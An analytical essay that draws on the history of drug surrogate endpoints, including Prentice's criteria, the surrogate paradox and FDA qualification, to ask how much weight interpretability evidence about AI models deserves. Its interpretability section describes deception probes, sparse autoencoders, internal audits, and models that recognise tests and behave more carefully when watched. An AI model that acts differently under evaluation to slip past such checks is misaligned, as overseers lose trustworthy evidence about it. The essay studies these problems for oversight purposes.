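# Surrogate endpoints in drug regulation as a precedent for accepting interpretability evidence about AI systems

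## What are surrogate endpoints, and why compare them with interpretability findings?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a drug trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about. Regulators accept some of these measurements because the outcome can take years to appear. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models now offer similar evidence when they infer how a model will behave from what they find inside it. The people who decide whether to release or halt an AI system must judge how much weight to give this evidence, and drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades.

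Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones until they break easily, is a clear example. *Denosumab for prevention of fractures in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis* (2009) reports a trial that counted fractures in 7,868 women aged 60 to 90. Each woman received an injection of either the drug denosumab or a placebo every six months for three years. New spinal fractures appeared in 2.3% of the women on denosumab and 7.2% of those on placebo. Hip fractures were rarer, at 0.7% and 1.2%. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference in hip fractures was roughly 20 women out of nearly 8,000, which is why such trials have to be so large and long.

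Entera Bio (2026) plans a trial of its bone-building tablet EB613 in about 750 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis. The main result will be the percentage change in hip bone density after 12 months. The trial will have about a tenth as many women as the one described above and take about a third of the time. The company says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for the American market, has accepted the design. Entera expects first results in the second half of 2028.

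Entera's trial can be small because bone density can be measured in every woman, whereas a fracture trial gets most of its information from the few who break a bone. In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) drew thousands of simulated trials from the data of large completed ones. The bone density results generally agreed with the observed fracture result once the simulated trials reached about 500 participants, although for spinal fractures 2 of the 11 studies still fell short of 90% agreement above that size. Entera's trial cannot show that fewer bones break, so the company has to rely on earlier trials of other drugs to link bone density to fractures.

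### The terms that regulators use

The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), uses *biomarker* to mean a defined characteristic, such as bone density or blood pressure, that is measured as an indicator of a normal process in the body, a disease process or a response to treatment. A *clinical endpoint* measures how a person feels, functions or survives, which a biomarker does not. It must be precise enough to analyse statistically, such as a hip fracture within 36 months. A *surrogate endpoint* replaces the clinical endpoint in a trial because investigators expect it to predict the clinical benefit or harm.

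Most biomarkers never serve as surrogate endpoints. The Working Group lists seven categories of biomarker, including diagnostic biomarkers, which detect a disease, and prognostic biomarkers, which indicate how it is likely to progress. It puts surrogate endpoints under response biomarkers, which show that a treatment has had some effect in the body. A biomarker can be very good for prognosis and still be unproven as a surrogate. In *Surrogate endpoints*, the biostatistician Ellenberg (1993) gave the example of prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood. Doctors at the time had ample data that its level predicted the course of prostate cancer, but they had only begun to learn whether men whose level fell most under treatment lived longer, which they needed to know before using it as a surrogate.

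Surrogates also come in grades, according to the evidence behind them:

- A *validated surrogate* has a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical data that an effect on the marker predicts a specific benefit. It can support ordinary approval with no further trial to demonstrate the benefit directly. Blood pressure is the standard example. As Ellenberg points out, lowering it does nothing for a patient there and then, but trials have amply shown that it prevents heart attacks and strokes, so a new blood-pressure drug need only lower blood pressure.
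- A *reasonably likely surrogate* has a strong rationale but not enough clinical data. It can support only *accelerated approval*, after which the company has to run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA relied on a marker of this grade, the clearing of amyloid plaque from the brain, when it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021.
- A *candidate surrogate* is still under evaluation.

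A marker holds one of these grades only for a particular *context of use*, a statement of how and for what purpose people may use it. *Proxy Praxis*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (2025), gives an example from cancer. The time a patient lives before the disease gets worse is highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer but shows little validity in breast cancer. When FDA (2025) recognised bone density as a validated surrogate in December 2025, it specified the context as the percentage change in total hip density at 24 months, measured with a particular kind of X-ray scan, in phase 3 trials (the large late-stage ones) of treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. That context doesn't cover men or readings at 12 months.

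Entera's trial nevertheless uses a 12-month reading, and the difference between qualification and acceptance matters here. *Qualification* is the FDA's formal finding that anyone may rely on a marker, in its stated context of use, in any drug programme. *Acceptance* is the agency's actual reliance on a marker, whether or not it has qualified it. Acceptance is far more common. *Confirming Hope*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the FDA's public table of surrogates it has accepted or would accept has over 200 entries, and that many markers labelled "validated" lack sufficient evidence of a link to any clinical outcome. By contrast, hip bone density is the only surrogate endpoint to have come through the FDA's qualification programme, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*. The time regulators took to trust a given marker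 can therefore be quite different depending on whether trust means acceptance or qualification.

Even a qualified marker supports only limited conclusions. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, stresses that the evidence for bone density holds at the level of trials, where drugs that raised average density more also tended to prevent more fractures. Statisticians call this *trial-level surrogacy*. The FDA's decision does not establish *individual-level surrogacy*, in which the change in one woman's density would predict whether she will break a bone. Kawaguchi also warns that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence, because the supporting trials tested drugs with older mechanisms.

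### What an interpretability finding is

A modern AI model is a long chain of arithmetic. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, write a simplified version of it as

$$O = \varphi(\dots\varphi(\varphi(XW_1)W_2)\dots W_k)$$

Here $X$ is the input turned into numbers, each $W$ is a grid of numbers adjusted during training, $\varphi$ is a fixed simple function, and $O$ is the output, such as the next word of a reply. The intermediate results, such as $\varphi(XW_1)$, are the model's *activations*. Anyone with full access to the model can record all of them, but they are hard to interpret because nobody assigned them a meaning. They are whatever numbers resulted from adjusting each $W$ to make the output right.

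An *interpretability finding* is a claim about a model that rests on these internal computations and not only on what the model says or does. The simplest tool for producing one is a *probe*. To build a probe for deception, researchers collect texts in which a model is lying and texts in which it is honest, record the activations $h$ at some point in the chain for each text, and fit a classifier of the form

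$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fitted numbers and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. On a new text, a high $p$ means that the activations resemble those from the lying examples. Whether the probe has picked up deception, or something that merely went along with deception in the examples, is a separate question, and the score alone does not answer it.

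A probe needs someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each set of activations as a weighted sum,

$$h \approx b + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_nd_n$$

with a penalty during training that pushes nearly all the weights $f_i$ to zero for any given text. Each direction $d_i$ is a *feature*. Researchers read the passages on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "flattery" or "computer code with a security flaw". They can then turn the feature up or down while the model runs and see whether the output changes as the label would suggest. The label remains a human interpretation, and some features fit theirs much better than others.

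In an *audit* of a model's internals, auditors use such tools to look for a hidden flaw or aim that the model's ordinary behaviour does not reveal. They might search for features that become active in suspicious contexts, run probes over many conversations, and then check what they think they have found against the model's behaviour.

A model can pass a behavioural test through more than one mechanism, and its behaviour outside the test depends on which one it uses. Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot inside a children's toy. A regulator writes a set of safe and dangerous requests, and the toy refuses all the dangerous ones. But every dangerous request in the set happens to contain the word "help", and the model may have learned only to refuse requests containing that word. If so, it would pass the test and still explain bomb-making to a child who phrased the request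 without it.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes this worse because it can change how the model behaves. Test scenarios often look artificial, and a model that detects this may act more carefully than it would in real use. Running more tests of the same sort does not help much, since they look artificial in the same way. This is a reason to want evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour. Interpretability does not fully avoid the problem, however. If a model behaves honestly because it has recognised a test, a deception probe run during that test will find no deception. A probe that detects whether the model has recognised the test might work better.

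### The comparison, and the argument built on it

| | Drug regulation | AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | a drug | a model, or a change to its training |
| Marker | hip bone density | an internal reading, such as a probe's score for deception |
| Outcome that matters | fractures | harmful behaviour in use |
| Who decides | the FDA | whoever decides on deployment: the developer, or a government body |

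Stanovsky and colleagues compare the testing of AI with drug trials and car crash tests in general terms. The row-by-row matching in the table is an inference from the definitions, and it is imperfect in two ways. First, a drug trial measures patients, not the drug. The match is fairly good if the drug corresponds to a training change and the patients to the models that undergo it, but if the model itself is the drug, it is hard to say who the patients are. Second, behavioural evidence, meaning what a model says and does in a test, is also a proxy for behaviour in use and not the outcome in the third row. The alternative to an interpretability finding is therefore usually another proxy, not the equivalent of a fracture count.

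Stanovsky and colleagues use the comparison to argue that, without a major technical breakthrough, governments cannot regulate deep learning the way they regulate drugs. They think sound testing needs a causal theory that connects the test to later performance. For example, we know from physics that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because the forces are smaller. They see no such theory for deep learning, and in early 2025 they judged that interpretability research fell well short of supplying one.

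They do concede that drug regulators work with incomplete theories and that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. Similarly, bone density had a plausible mechanism from the start, but according to Kawaguchi the FDA relied on analyses across many trials that linked gains in density to reductions in fractures. The lack of a theory would therefore not by itself rule out interpretability findings, but researchers would need a great deal of data that is difficult to collect. They would have to take readings from many models first and then observe how those models behaved in use.

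The argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion.

1. *Regulators took years to trust surrogate endpoints.* The project that won qualification for hip bone density, for instance, began in 2013 and succeeded in December 2025. The test of this premise is how long other markers took, and also what happened under accelerated approval, where the FDA acted on markers before the evidence was complete.
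2. *They had good reasons to take that long.* Ellenberg names two. A drug can improve the marker and still do little for the patient, or do harm by another route, and a marker that works for one class of drug can fail for a class with a different mechanism. What a marker must show before it can replace an outcome bears on this premise, as does the record of trusted markers that proved wrong. The Institute for Progress blames much of the delay over bone density on procedure and poor incentives instead. To the extent that this is right, the precedent may forecast how slowly people will come to trust a new kind of evidence, but it gives them no reason to be slow.
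3. *Interpretability findings are markers in the same sense.* A probe that flags deception in a finished model looks more like a diagnostic biomarker than a surrogate endpoint. It becomes a surrogate when someone offers a lower score after retraining as proof that the model is now safer. Whether researchers could validate an interpretability measure for that second use is the main test here.
4. *So decision-makers may take years to trust interpretability findings.* Three questions test this conclusion directly. One is how much weight AI developers already give such findings when they decide on deployment. Another is whether the causes of delay in medicine are present in AI at all. The last is whether stopping something takes less proof than approving it, because a reading too weak to clear a model for release might still be strong enough to hold one back.

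## What must be shown before a marker can stand in for an outcome?

Regulators had good reason to be slow to accept markers, because a marker can track an outcome closely and still mislead them about a drug's effect. For example, people with nicotine stains on their fingers get lung cancer more often, so the stains are a decent predictor of who will fall ill. But a soap that removed the stains would prevent no cancers, because smoking causes both the stains and the cancer.

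In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), the biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A regulator needs to know whether a treatment's effect on the marker predicts its effect on the outcome. This is a much stronger requirement than correlation, because a treatment can change the marker without changing whatever made the marker and the outcome correlate.

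### Prentice's criteria

The biostatistician Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal definition. Write $Z$ for the treatment group (1 for the drug, 0 for the placebo), $S$ for the marker and $T$ for the true outcome. In Prentice's definition, $S$ is a surrogate for $T$ if a test of whether the drug affects $S$ is also a valid test of whether it affects $T$:

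$$P(S\mid Z)=P(S)\iff P(T\mid Z)=P(T)$$

The left side means that the marker has the same distribution in both groups, and the right side means the same for the outcome. Prentice then gave criteria that researchers can try to check with trial data. The two that matter most are

$$P(T\mid S)\neq P(T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(T\mid S,Z)=P(T\mid S)$$

The first condition is that the marker is correlated with the outcome. The second, and key, condition is that the outcome is independent of treatment once the marker is known. If you know a patient's marker value, learning whether she took the drug tells you nothing more about her likely outcome. In practice, researchers usually also require that the drug have a significant effect on both the marker and the outcome, as in the multiple sclerosis study *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*.

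The key condition does its work in one step of algebra. The chance of an outcome in each group is an average over the possible marker values:

$$P(T\mid Z)=\sum_s P(T\mid S=s,Z)\,P(S=s\mid Z)=\sum_s P(T\mid S=s)\,P(S=s\mid Z)$$

The second equality uses the key condition. On its right-hand side, $Z$ appears only in the distribution of the marker, so a drug that does not change that distribution cannot change the distribution of the outcome either.

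Suppose 30 of every 1,000 untreated patients die during a trial of a hypothetical drug. The marker is high in 400 of the 1,000 and normal in the other 600. The drug halves the number of patients with a high marker.

| Per 1,000 patients | High marker | Normal marker | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 24 of 400 die (6%) | 6 of 600 die (1%) | 30 |
| On the drug | 12 of 200 die (6%) | 8 of 800 die (1%) | 20 |

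The key condition holds here because the death rate at each level of the marker is the same with the drug as without it. The drug prevents 10 deaths by moving 200 patients from a 6% risk to a 1% risk.

In this example the marker and the outcome each have only two values. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria are equivalent to the definition only in this case. With more than two marker levels, a drug could move some patients to a safer level and others to a more dangerous one, and the changes in risk could cancel out, so that the drug affects the marker but not the outcome.

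### Why the key condition is hard to establish

Fleming and DeMets say that researchers can usually verify the correlation easily but not the key condition. One difficulty is that they have to show that something is zero. Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, writes the drug's effects on the marker and the outcome as two regressions:

$$S=\mu_S+\alpha Z+\varepsilon_S\qquad\qquad T=\mu_T+\beta Z+\varepsilon_T$$

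To test the key condition, researchers add the marker to the second regression and look at what remains of the drug's effect:

$$T=\mu+\beta_S Z+\gamma S+\varepsilon$$

If the marker captures the drug's whole effect on the outcome, $\beta_S$ is zero. The usual test passes the marker when $\beta_S$ is not statistically significant. This is a much weaker requirement, because few effects reach significance in a small trial. Suppose the invented drug also had a side effect that killed 5 patients per 1,000, half as many as it saved. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would usually fail to detect it.

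Another option is to measure how much of the drug's effect the marker explains. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace this idea to a 1992 paper by Freedman and colleagues. The usual formula is $1-\beta_S/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the drug's total effect on the outcome and $\beta_S$ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the marker. The result can fall outside 0–100% when a drug has effects in opposite directions. For the drug with the small side effect, $\beta$ is $-5$ deaths per 1,000 (10 prevented, 5 caused) and $\beta_S$ is $+5$, so the formula gives 200%.

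A larger trial would estimate $\beta_S$ more precisely, but it would not remove confounding. *Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) explains that although randomisation makes the drug and placebo groups alike, patients with a normal marker in one group may still differ from those with a normal marker in the other. In the table above, 800 patients on the drug have a normal marker, and 200 of them have it only because of the drug. If those 200 were sicker to begin with, the death rate among patients with a normal marker would be higher on the drug than off it, even if the drug only lowered the marker. Researchers can adjust for how sick the patients were, but they often understand a new marker too poorly to know what to adjust for.

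Wolfson and Henn examine a way around this called *principal stratification*, in which researchers would group patients by the two marker values each would have, one with the drug and one without. If the marker is a good surrogate, the drug should not change the outcome of patients whose marker it would not change, and it should change the outcome of those whose marker it would change enough. This comparison is fair because the grouping depends only on what patients were like before treatment. But each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so researchers never observe both values. Even an infinitely large trial would not reveal which group each patient belongs to without further assumptions. These assumptions are easier to make for some markers. For example, if the marker is a substance that the body produces only from the drug, every patient has the same value without the drug, and only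 the value with the drug can be missing.

The condition may also be too strict. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. Few drugs do exactly one thing, and a marker that misses a small part of a drug's effect fails the condition even if it would lead regulators to the right decision nearly every time.

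### How the causal paths can go wrong

Fleming and DeMets drew causal diagrams to explain why markers that correlate with an outcome fail to stand in for it. In the best case, the disease and the drug both affect the outcome only through the marker. The other four diagrams show departures from this case.

| Diagram | Causal structure | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The disease causes both the marker and the outcome, but the marker does not cause the outcome | The drug changes the marker and patients are no better off |
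| B | The disease harms patients by several paths, and the drug blocks only the one through the marker | The benefit is smaller than the marker suggests |
| C | The drug works by a path that does not run through the marker, or the marker is insensitive to it | The drug helps patients and the marker misses it |
| D | The drug also affects the outcome by a mechanism that has nothing to do with the disease | The marker improves and the true effect could be anything |

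The nicotine stains are an example of diagram A. The problem in diagram B is less obvious because the marker is a cause of the outcome. Patients with a high marker tend to have severe disease, which also harms them in other ways. A drug that lowers the marker leaves those other harms in place, so a treated patient with a normal marker remains worse off than someone whose marker was always normal.

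In diagram C, relying on the marker can lead to rejecting a good drug. Fleming and DeMets give the example of interferon gamma, which cut serious infections by 70% in children with a rare immune disorder but had no detectable effect on the laboratory markers.

They consider diagram D, in which the drug has an extra effect that doesn't involve the disease, the most plausible explanation for most failures. It is also the hardest to guard against, because researchers often don't know the extra mechanism exists, and a detailed understanding of how the disease harms patients does not help much.

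Even in the best case, a trial that relies on a marker may underestimate a drug's benefit if the marker is noisy, or overestimate it if the change in the marker is real but too small or too brief to matter. In 1996, overestimation was a concern with the new protease inhibitors for HIV, which greatly reduced the amount of virus in the blood, but only for a short time.

### The surrogate paradox

In Diagram D, a drug can prevent deaths through the marker and still increase deaths overall. In the invented drug example, 30 of every 1,000 untreated patients die, and acting on the marker prevents 10 of those deaths. If the drug also has a second effect, perhaps on the heart, that kills another 25 patients per 1,000 whatever their marker value, deaths rise from 30 to $30-10+25=45$ per 1,000.

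| Per 1,000 patients | High marker | Normal marker | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 24 of 400 die (6%) | 6 of 600 die (1%) | 30 |
| On the drug, with the second effect | 17 of 200 die (8.5%) | 28 of 800 die (3.5%) | 45 |

This is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a drug improves the marker and a better marker goes with a better outcome, yet the drug makes the outcome worse. Among patients on the drug, those with a high marker still die more than twice as often as those with a normal one, so rechecking the correlation in treated patients would reveal no problem. The data do show, however, that Prentice's key condition fails, because among patients with a normal marker, 3.5% die on the drug and 1% die off it.

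But a researcher would see the extra deaths only in a trial large enough to count deaths, and the purpose of a surrogate is to avoid such trials. With 200 patients in each group, the drug would reduce the number with a high marker from about 80 to about 40, which is very strong evidence of an effect on the marker. There would be about 9 deaths with the drug and 6 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

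The paradox can occur without a side effect. Suppose a higher marker raises the risk of death in only 200 of 1,000 patients. The drug lowers the marker by 10 units in the other 800 and raises it by 10 units in those 200. The average falls by 6 units, which looks like an improvement, but more patients die.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and Molenberghs extended Prentice's approach in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (1998). According to Weir and Taylor's survey of methods, they proposed two measures for a single trial: the association between marker and outcome after adjusting for treatment, and the *relative effect*, $\beta/\alpha$, which is the drug's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the marker.

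One trial yields only one ratio for the relative effect, which isn't enough to tell whether the next drug will have the same ratio. Without its second effect, the invented drug prevents 10 deaths for every 200 patients whose marker it normalises, but with that effect it causes 15 deaths for the same change in the marker.

The solution was to pool many trials. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, the model is

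$$S_{ij}=\mu_{Si}+\alpha_i Z_{ij}+\varepsilon_{Sij}\qquad\qquad T_{ij}=\mu_{Ti}+\beta_i Z_{ij}+\varepsilon_{Tij}$$

Each trial now has its own effect on the marker, $\alpha_i$, and on the outcome, $\beta_i$. The model gives a formula for each of the two kinds of surrogacy that Kawaguchi distinguished for bone density.

*Individual-level surrogacy* depends on how closely the two error terms move together, that is, whether a patient whose marker is better than average for her group also tends to have a better outcome than average:

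$$R^2_{\text{indiv}}=\frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{TT}}$$

Here $\sigma_{ST}$ is the covariance of the two errors, and $\sigma_{SS}$ and $\sigma_{TT}$ are their variances.

For *trial-level surrogacy*, plot each trial as a point, with its effect on the marker along the bottom and its effect on the outcome up the side, and fit a line:

$$\beta_i=\lambda_0+\lambda_1\alpha_i+u_i\qquad\qquad R^2_{\text{trial}}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u_i)}{\operatorname{Var}(\beta_i)}$$

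An $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ of 1 means that every trial lies on the regression line, so the effect on the marker exactly predicts the effect on the outcome, while a value of 0 means that the effect on the marker doesn't help with the prediction.

A marker can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. A noisy marker may be a poor predictor of any one patient's outcome and still work well across trials, because the noise averages out over hundreds of people. A marker can also predict individual patients' outcomes very well and fail across trials. The CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, predicts how HIV patients will fare, but Fleming and DeMets compare its accuracy across trials to a coin toss. In 16 trials they describe, it improved in 7 of the 8 where treatment delayed AIDS or death and in 6 of the 8 where treatment did not.

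The trial-level measure is the one that matters for approving drugs. NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for, says in its guidance that patient-level association alone is not sufficient, particularly when it comes from a single trial (quoted in Weir and Taylor).

Every point on the plot is a completed trial that measured the real outcome, so a marker cannot have good trial-level evidence until many slow trials have finished. This is part of why it takes so long to trust a surrogate.

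The method has technical problems as well. Nobody knows the true $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, only estimates, and small trials give poor ones. A single model of all the patients and trials can allow for this, but Weir and Taylor report that it proved computationally burdensome, so its developers also offered a simpler version in two stages. Another problem was that the individual-level formula changed with the type of outcome, such as survival time or a yes-or-no event. Alonso and Molenberghs addressed this in 2007 with a measure that works across types:

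$$R_h^2=\frac{EP(T)-EP(T\mid S)}{EP(T)}$$

$EP$ is entropy power, a measure of uncertainty, so $R_h^2$ is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that knowing the marker removes. The trial-level formula replaces $T$ and $S$ with the treatment effects $\beta_i$ and $\alpha_i$.

### How large a marker effect is enough?

None of this establishes how high the R-squared has to be. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care uses fixed cut-offs, though Weir and Taylor think context should matter too. Another approach is to estimate the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest change in the marker that would let regulators be confident that a new drug helps patients at all.

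Suppose past trials suggest a benefit of 5 points for each one-unit gain in the marker, and the prediction for any new trial has a margin of plus or minus 10 points.

| Marker gain in the new trial | Predicted benefit | Range of plausible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 5 points | −5 to 15 |
| 2 units | 10 points | 0 to 20 |
| 3 units | 15 points | 5 to 25 |

The bottom of the range is above zero only when $5g-10>0$, where $g$ is the gain, so the threshold is 2 units. A gain of 1 unit in a trial predicts a benefit but doesn't rule out zero benefit or harm.

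The new trial's result is also uncertain. If the measured gain is 2.5 units with a margin of error of 1 unit, the true gain might be only 1.5, so a cautious regulator would want the whole range to lie above 2.

The threshold is useful because it expresses the quality of the evidence in the same units as the trial result. With fewer past trials or more scatter among them, the band might be plus or minus 20 points, and the threshold would double to 4 units. If no drug had ever moved the marker by 4 units, the marker would be useless for approvals, even if its R-squared was fairly high. Treating the band as fixed is a simplification, since in real data it widens for gains far from those that past trials produced.

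### Why a new kind of drug is a problem

All these predictions depend on the new trial resembling the old ones. Suppose every past trial tested a drug like the first version of the invented one, which affects deaths only through the marker. Leaving aside measurement error, every trial would show 1 death prevented for each 20 patients whose marker the drug normalised. The points would lie exactly on a line, $R^2_{\text{trial}}$ would be 1 and the prediction band would have no width. If a new drug with the second effect normalised the marker in 200 patients per 1,000, the line would predict 10 fewer deaths, but there would be 15 more. Nothing in the past data would indicate this risk, because none of the drugs tested had the second effect.

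A marker is therefore validated for a class of treatments. Extending that validation to a new drug is reasonable if the drug acts on the disease by the same path, but this covers only the intended effect. The new drug must also have no important side effects beyond those of the older drugs, and a marker cannot show that.

Researchers disagree about how far evidence for a marker from older drugs extends to newer ones, even for blood pressure, which Ellenberg regarded as settled. Three years after her article, Fleming and DeMets accepted blood pressure as a marker for low-dose diuretics, which had reduced strokes and heart attacks in large trials, but said it could mislead for newer classes such as calcium channel blockers. At that time, no completed randomised trial had shown whether those newer drugs prevented heart attacks or deaths in people treated only for high blood pressure. An R-squared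 calculated from the older drugs cannot settle this disagreement.

Some markers probably transfer better than others. Ellenberg suggested that tumour shrinkage might be fairly safe across different types of cancer drug, because any treatment that helps has to stop the tumour growing, whatever its mechanism. Laboratory markers worried her more because they are further removed from what happens to the patient. Still, even if every effective drug must improve a marker, an ineffective drug can improve it too. In a pooled analysis of almost 1,400 patients with advanced colorectal cancer, which Fleming and DeMets cite, adding a second drug raised the share whose tumours shrank from 11% to 23%, but survival hardly changed.

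Regulators therefore look at biology as well as statistics. According to Ayupova, Solovyeva and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, the international guideline on statistics in drug trials, ICH E9, bases the case for a surrogate on biological plausibility, how well the marker predicts the outcome, and trial evidence that effects on the marker correspond to effects on the outcome. Fleming and DeMets are stricter and want an in-depth understanding of the disease and of the drug's intended and unintended effects. They admit this is rarely achievable, so they would mostly keep surrogates for early trials that decide which drugs to test in a large trial.

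### New patients and machine-learned markers

Recent work on methods has made more progress in applying markers to new patients than to new drugs. Suppose a gain in the marker predicts a benefit of 5 points in men and 1 point in women. In a trial that is 80% men, the average benefit is $0.8\times5+0.2\times1=4.2$ points. In a population that is 20% men, it is 1.8 points. Researchers who know the benefit for each sex and the mix of patients can correct for the difference by reweighting.

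Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, do this with many patient characteristics at once. They need outcomes and markers from one trial but only baseline characteristics from the new population. They assume that patients with the same characteristics would respond in the same way in both places, and that the original trial included every kind of patient found in the new one. They then score a marker by how much it reduces the error in predicting each patient's benefit:

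$$\mathcal{R}=E(\Delta_Y^2)-E\big[(\Delta_Y-\Delta_g)^2\big]$$

$\Delta_Y$ is the treatment's effect on a patient's outcome, and $\Delta_g$ is its effect on a score calculated from her marker. When $\mathcal{R}$ is zero, using the score is no better than ignoring the marker. Nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated, so the data fit many possible values of $\mathcal{R}$. Liu and colleagues choose the score for which the lowest of these values is highest. A positive lowest value is reassuring, but a zero may only mean that the data are inconclusive. Even a positive result does not by itself rule out the ordinary surrogate paradox. The method also carries over the same treatment's effects to new patients, so it offers no protection when the drug is new.

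Machine learning can also build a marker out of many measurements. The obvious approach is to train a model to predict the outcome and use its prediction as the surrogate. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, explain that this can go wrong because the model may rely on measurements that predict the outcome but that the treatment does not affect, or that merely share a cause with it. Choosing a marker whose average effect matches the average effect on the outcome is too easy a test. Under mild assumptions, you can take any measurement that the treatment changes and multiply it by the right number to get a match. They instead look for a function $f$ of the measurements whose treatment effect matches the effect on the outcome for each type of patient $X$:

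$$\min_f\;E_X\big[(\tau_Y(X)-\tau_{f(S)}(X))^2\big]$$

In tests on simulated data and one real experiment, a version of this method predicted the effect on the outcome better than established methods did. But the method assumes that Prentice's key condition holds for the whole set of measurements together with the patient's characteristics. This assumption is more plausible for many measurements than for one marker, because many measurements are likely to capture more of a drug's effects. Researchers still have to argue for it case by case.

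In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) show that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether a learned marker is a good surrogate. In their simulation, two hidden variables determine the outcome, and the treatment changes only the first. One model received the first variable with some noise and the second exactly. Another received the first exactly and the second with noise. The two models predicted the outcome equally well, with an R-squared of 0.807. The model with the noisy first variable underestimated the treatment effect by 0.217, about a third of the true effect implied by the simulation's equations. The other model was off by only 0.010.

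They also tried this on real patients, with a model that predicts heart failure from electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They trained it on patients who had taken neither anthracyclines nor trastuzumab, two kinds of breast cancer treatment that can cause heart failure. It predicted heart failure well, scoring 0.847 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they compared its predictions before and after treatment, the predictions tracked the harm from anthracyclines better than the harm from trastuzumab, which researchers think damages the heart by a different mechanism. Only 195 patients took trastuzumab, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if learned markers have the same trouble with new mechanisms as older markers do. Dean and colleagues are more optimistic about AI that only automates a reading pathologists already make,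 because an accurate model is then about as good a surrogate as the reading it replaces.

They also offer a correction that uses real outcomes from some of the treated patients to estimate the model's error and adjust the result. In the simulation, it nearly removed the first model's error using outcomes from 5% of patients, and its estimate was more than twice as precise as one based on those outcomes alone. Researchers still have to wait for those outcomes, so the correction can make a study smaller but not much shorter.

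## How long have regulators taken to accept a surrogate endpoint?

Trial-level evidence for any marker takes years to build up because it depends on trials finishing, but the number of years has varied widely. Tests for the amount of HIV in a patient's blood came into routine use in the mid-1990s, and within a few years the FDA was willing to grant ordinary approvals based on them. Doctors have routinely measured bone density since the 1980s, but the FDA did not qualify it as a surrogate until December 2025.

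Part of this gap comes from comparing acceptance with qualification. The FDA accepted the HIV measurement without formal qualification, while bone density went through a qualification programme, which is slower and serves a different purpose.

### The two American routes

A company that wants to use a surrogate can ask the FDA to accept it for one drug. They discuss the endpoint while the company plans its trial, and the FDA makes its final decision when it rules on the marketing application. Collins, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Hurry Up and Wait*, describe this as the more common route. The burden on the company is relatively light because it has to defend the marker only for its own drug. But the agreement doesn't extend to other drugs, so the next company has to negotiate again.

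The other route is the Biomarker Qualification Program, which the FDA started in 2007. In December 2016 Congress gave it a formal structure in a law called the 21st Century Cures Act. A team now has to get through three stages:

1. In the *letter of intent*, the team describes the marker, the need for it and the context of use it proposes.
2. In the *qualification plan*, it sets out the evidence it has and the studies and analyses it will carry out to fill the gaps.
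3. In the *full qualification package*, it submits the results. If the FDA agrees, it qualifies the marker.

Each stage ends with an FDA review. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the agency first proposed to take three to four months to review the letter, six to eight for the plan and eight to ten for the package, or about a year and a half to two years in total. A committee that included senior leaders from across the FDA's drug centre would make the final decision on each submission.

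The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has a similar pair of routes. A company can discuss an endpoint for its own drug through the agency's scientific advice service, or a team can seek qualification for general use. Early on, the team can ask for *qualification advice*, which is confidential guidance on what evidence it still needs. When the evidence is ready, the agency's committee on human medicines can publish a draft for comment and then issue a *qualification opinion* that the method is acceptable for a stated use. This opinion is roughly equivalent to American qualification, but a European team that already has its data can apply for it directly, while an American team has to pass all three stages in order.

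### How the American programme has performed

Collins and colleagues, who work for the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, examined the FDA's public database of projects as of 1 July 2025. The agency had accepted 61 of the 99 projects listed and qualified 8 biomarkers. It had reviewed all 8 under the process it used before the 2016 law, and the most recent dated from 2018. So in eight and a half years, no project had completed the law's three stages.

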